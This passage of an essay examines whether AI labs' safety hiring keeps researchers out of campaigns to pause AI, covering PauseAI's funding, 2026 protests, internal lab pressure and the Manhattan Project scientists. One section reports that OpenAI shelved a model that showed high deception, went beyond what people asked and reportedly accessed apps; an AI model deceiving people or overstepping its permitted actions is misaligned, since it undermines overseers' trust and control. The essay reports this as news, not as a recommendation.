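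The share may also be rising. In February 2026 the organizers of a private meeting of leaders in the field asked them to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy was among the top choices, while only 15% of the 58 who answered chose technical safety research. One respondent complained that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs." But another participant criticized the guest list as narrow, and choosing advocacy did not commit anyone to doing it.

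The evidence makes 5% a much better guess than 30% for the share of safety staff who would otherwise have campaigned to slow AI. At 5%, the labs would have kept 13 or 14 people out of the movement, equal to more than a third of the staff that PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI had between them.

### Other reasons the campaigns are small

PauseAI might not have been able to pay those 13 or 14 people. It reports that it has run on less than $600,000 since it began in 2023, across more than 15 countries, not counting PauseAI US, which is a separate organization. In 2026, a mid-level engineer at Anthropic could plausibly earn that much in little more than a year. McAleese's count of 20 staff at PauseAI must include either the US group or many people who work for very little.

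Earlier in 2026 PauseAI expected its money to run out in October. It described itself as limited mainly by funding, whereas the leaders who met in February broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent, not money. Both may be right, since a well-funded research institute can struggle to find good researchers while a protest group turns down willing organizers it can't pay. If so, closing the labs' safety teams would help the research institute much more than the protest group.

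The companies' political allies have far more to spend. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that can raise unlimited sums), backs candidates who favor AI development. According to Transformer, it has reported raising more than $75 million and claims a total of $140 million. That is at least 125 times all the money PauseAI has ever had.

Funders may have several reasons for giving campaigns so little. PauseAI says people in the field commonly think a public movement would be less useful than other work, or too hard to build. Akshyae Singh, who runs a program for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the field tends not to try things without "absolute concrete proof" that they work. Nobody can prove that a new kind of campaign works until someone has funded one.

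Public outreach can also quickly embarrass a respectable organization. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language. An episode like this could make a cautious funder wary of paying for public outreach, even if the funder had no friends at Anthropic.

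But the labs may also contribute to the lack of money, if the ties to lab staff that Elmore complains about lead some donors to hold back. No one seems to have interviewed funders about this, and they might not recognize the influence.

Distaste for protest is a better rival explanation because it existed before the labs had many jobs to offer. Elmore has every reason to blame the labs, but according to Transformer, she has said that in-person protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting." She was describing the community the labs recruit from, so if she is right, most of the 300 would not have protested anyway.

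Some people have considered a mass movement and decided against it. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that such a movement would push crude or unworkable proposals, and that its more extreme members would damage the reputation of moderate groups. He considers expert credibility one of the field's greatest strengths and fears that a badly run popular campaign would waste it. Someone could hold this view without working at a lab. Cathy Rogers, a researcher who studies social movements, thinks many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects.

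The last common explanation is that people, including Neel Nanda, doubt a halt is politically possible. Campaigners reply that this doubt is self-fulfilling, and that moderation has not worked very well either, since California's governor vetoed even the moderate SB 1047.

Voters seem more open to slowing AI than many insiders assume. The day after Coxon resigned, the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it. People often tell pollsters they like a bill they have only just heard of, so this is weak evidence that Congress would pass it. But the survey does make an expected lack of public support a poor reason not to campaign.

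### How the protests grew in 2026

In March, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's offices for the Stop the AI Race protest. Sloan (2026) writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that the same campaign drew a crowd in the "low hundreds" on July 11, when it marched from OpenAI's offices to Anthropic's. Sloan took part and sympathized with the marchers, but the figure does not seem inflated.

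Growth was clearer in London. Earlier in the year PauseAI brought out 300 people there for what it called the largest AI safety protest so far. On November 21 its supporters marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand a pause. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) both put the crowd at about a thousand. Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* said only that hundreds came. If a thousand is right, PauseAI's largest march more than tripled in size within a year.

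Two weeks later, hundreds more marched through London with Pull The Plug UK and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group known for civil disobedience. Mills reports that they wanted urgent regulation of AI and an end to the huge expansion of data centers.

In the US, the group Irreplaceable organized a national walkout on October 20 to demand a freeze on AI. The 18 partners listed on its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, include National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and several youth groups. Only about three, including Stop the AI Race, focus mainly on AI. One of the protests took place outside OpenAI's headquarters (KQED, *Freeze AI Now*, 2026). Under the heading "In their own words," the sign-up page includes a quote from someone who says that AI could kill all humans and puts the chance above 10%. The view and the figure are both Hubinger's,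 so the quote seems to come from a safety researcher who still works at Anthropic.

These crowds grew while the labs employed hundreds of safety staff, though the movement might have grown faster without that hiring. Nobody publishes regular membership figures for the campaigns or headcounts for the safety teams, and comparing the two would prove little anyway in a year with so many frightening incidents.

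The backgrounds of the people who joined the movement may be more informative than their number. A nurse or a climate activist was never going to choose between protesting and taking a job testing Claude. As more of the movement comes from unions and youth groups, the number of marchers depends less on what a few hundred AI researchers do.

Researchers could still contribute something that new supporters can't. Alex McCoy, who is building left-wing support for the political group Humans First, told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Leicht worries that a coalition like that will eventually drop its demands about extinction. If he is right, the movement needs people who can explain to a union meeting or a Senate committee how humans could lose control of AI, and losing a safety researcher who would have done that hurts the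 movement more than losing one of a thousand marchers.

### Whether pressure inside the labs can replace campaigning

Losing campaigners would matter less if the same people slowed their employers down from within. Two decisions in 2026 seem to be examples of this, though safety staff played a much clearer part in one than in the other.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote the June post in which the company called for an option to pause, according to Quartz (2026). Clark has long been one of the company's leaders, so the post is better evidence of what executives wanted to say than of pressure from the safety team. Safety staff may have argued for it internally, but there seems to be no public account of this.

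Protesters have about as good a claim to credit for the Anthropic post. Since the spring, Stop the AI Race had been asking the head of every major lab to commit publicly to a pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. Sloan thought the post matched the spirit of that demand, with a few extra clauses. In the passage he quotes, the company says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did too. The similarity doesn't show that the protest caused the post, since Anthropic's leaders had their own reasons to worry about AI that improves itself.

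Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic made its offer conditional on well-resourced labs in several countries agreeing to stop under the same conditions. Staff at one company can't bring about such an agreement. Governments would have to negotiate and enforce it, and they are more likely to try if voters demand it. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told its organizers she agreed with them but wanted to see more public support. Pressure inside a lab can prepare the company to accept an agreement, but people outside still have to campaign for one.

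Safety staff had a more definite role at OpenAI in September. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the decision was probably expensive.

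This is good evidence that safety work can stop a release. Staff tested the model, the results were bad, and a safety executive explained the decision to the press. It is less clear who made the final decision, or whether the company would have decided the same way in a quieter month. Coxon had resigned three weeks earlier, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face hack. An executive deciding whether to release a deceptive model that September would have been thinking about politicians and the public as well as the safety team.

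Cancelling a model is also very different from slowing AI development. Engineers can fix the faults and train another version, and Gangwar notes that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed," including three in the preceding weeks. A halt advocate could fairly say that the safety team had improved the company's next product.

The labs' temporary pauses in training are closer to what campaigners want. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier model development after the Hugging Face hack. In September Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern among their researchers. If so, employees affected the pace of development, which no street protest has clearly done. But the incident frightened executives too, and OpenAI's chief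 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't need junior colleagues to persuade him. He wrote that he didn't think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

Employees could apply much stronger pressure by refusing to work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for researchers at seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Only people with lab jobs could do this, so if it happened, campaigners would be glad they had taken those jobs. The proposal dates from May 2026, and no such walkout has happened. The paper leaves open whether Western researchers would take part without the Chinese labs, and how free Chinese researchers would be to join.

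None of these cases shows pressure from inside a company replacing pressure from outside. Staff at a worried company can make it cancel a model or pause temporarily, and they probably succeed more often when executives also fear regulators and bad publicity. If so, safety teams and the campaigns against the labs help each other more than either side tends to admit, and losing organizers would weaken the safety teams too.

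### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs, are the best-known example of insiders who later campaigned to control what they had made. During the war, the project kept them almost completely silent. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. He is usually thought to be the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. He later recalled agreeing to hide his reason from his colleagues and to say he was worried about his wife in Poland.

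Leo Szilard had helped persuade the US government to start work on the bomb. In July 1945, he and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. In a poll of 150 scientists at the same laboratory that month, only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. But Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, discouraged people from circulating the petition there, and it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6.

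After the war, the scientists could say what they had been working on, and many went back to universities. Within months they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Its members lobbied against a bill they thought would give the military too much power over atomic research, and helped win the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge. Legislators listened to them because they had built the bomb. Many of them wanted international control most of all, but that effort failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

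In the estimate's terms, s was close to 1 until August 1945, and m was very high afterward. The physicists could hardly have campaigned about a weapon the public didn't know existed, so the project took almost nobody from the later movement and gave it most of its leaders. This is the most favorable precedent for people who defend taking a job at a lab.

The precedent is less encouraging for today's safety researchers because their circumstances differ. The public already knows about AI, so these researchers could campaign now. The physicists went home when the war ended, whereas a lab job has no natural end and the shares keep vesting. Many of the physicists also had university careers to return to and no financial interest in the bomb.

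The timing should worry halt advocates most. Szilard's petition failed before anyone had used the bomb. The federation partly succeeded, but by then two cities had been destroyed and everyone could see what the scientists were talking about. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone don't think former insiders will get the chance to organize after a disaster.
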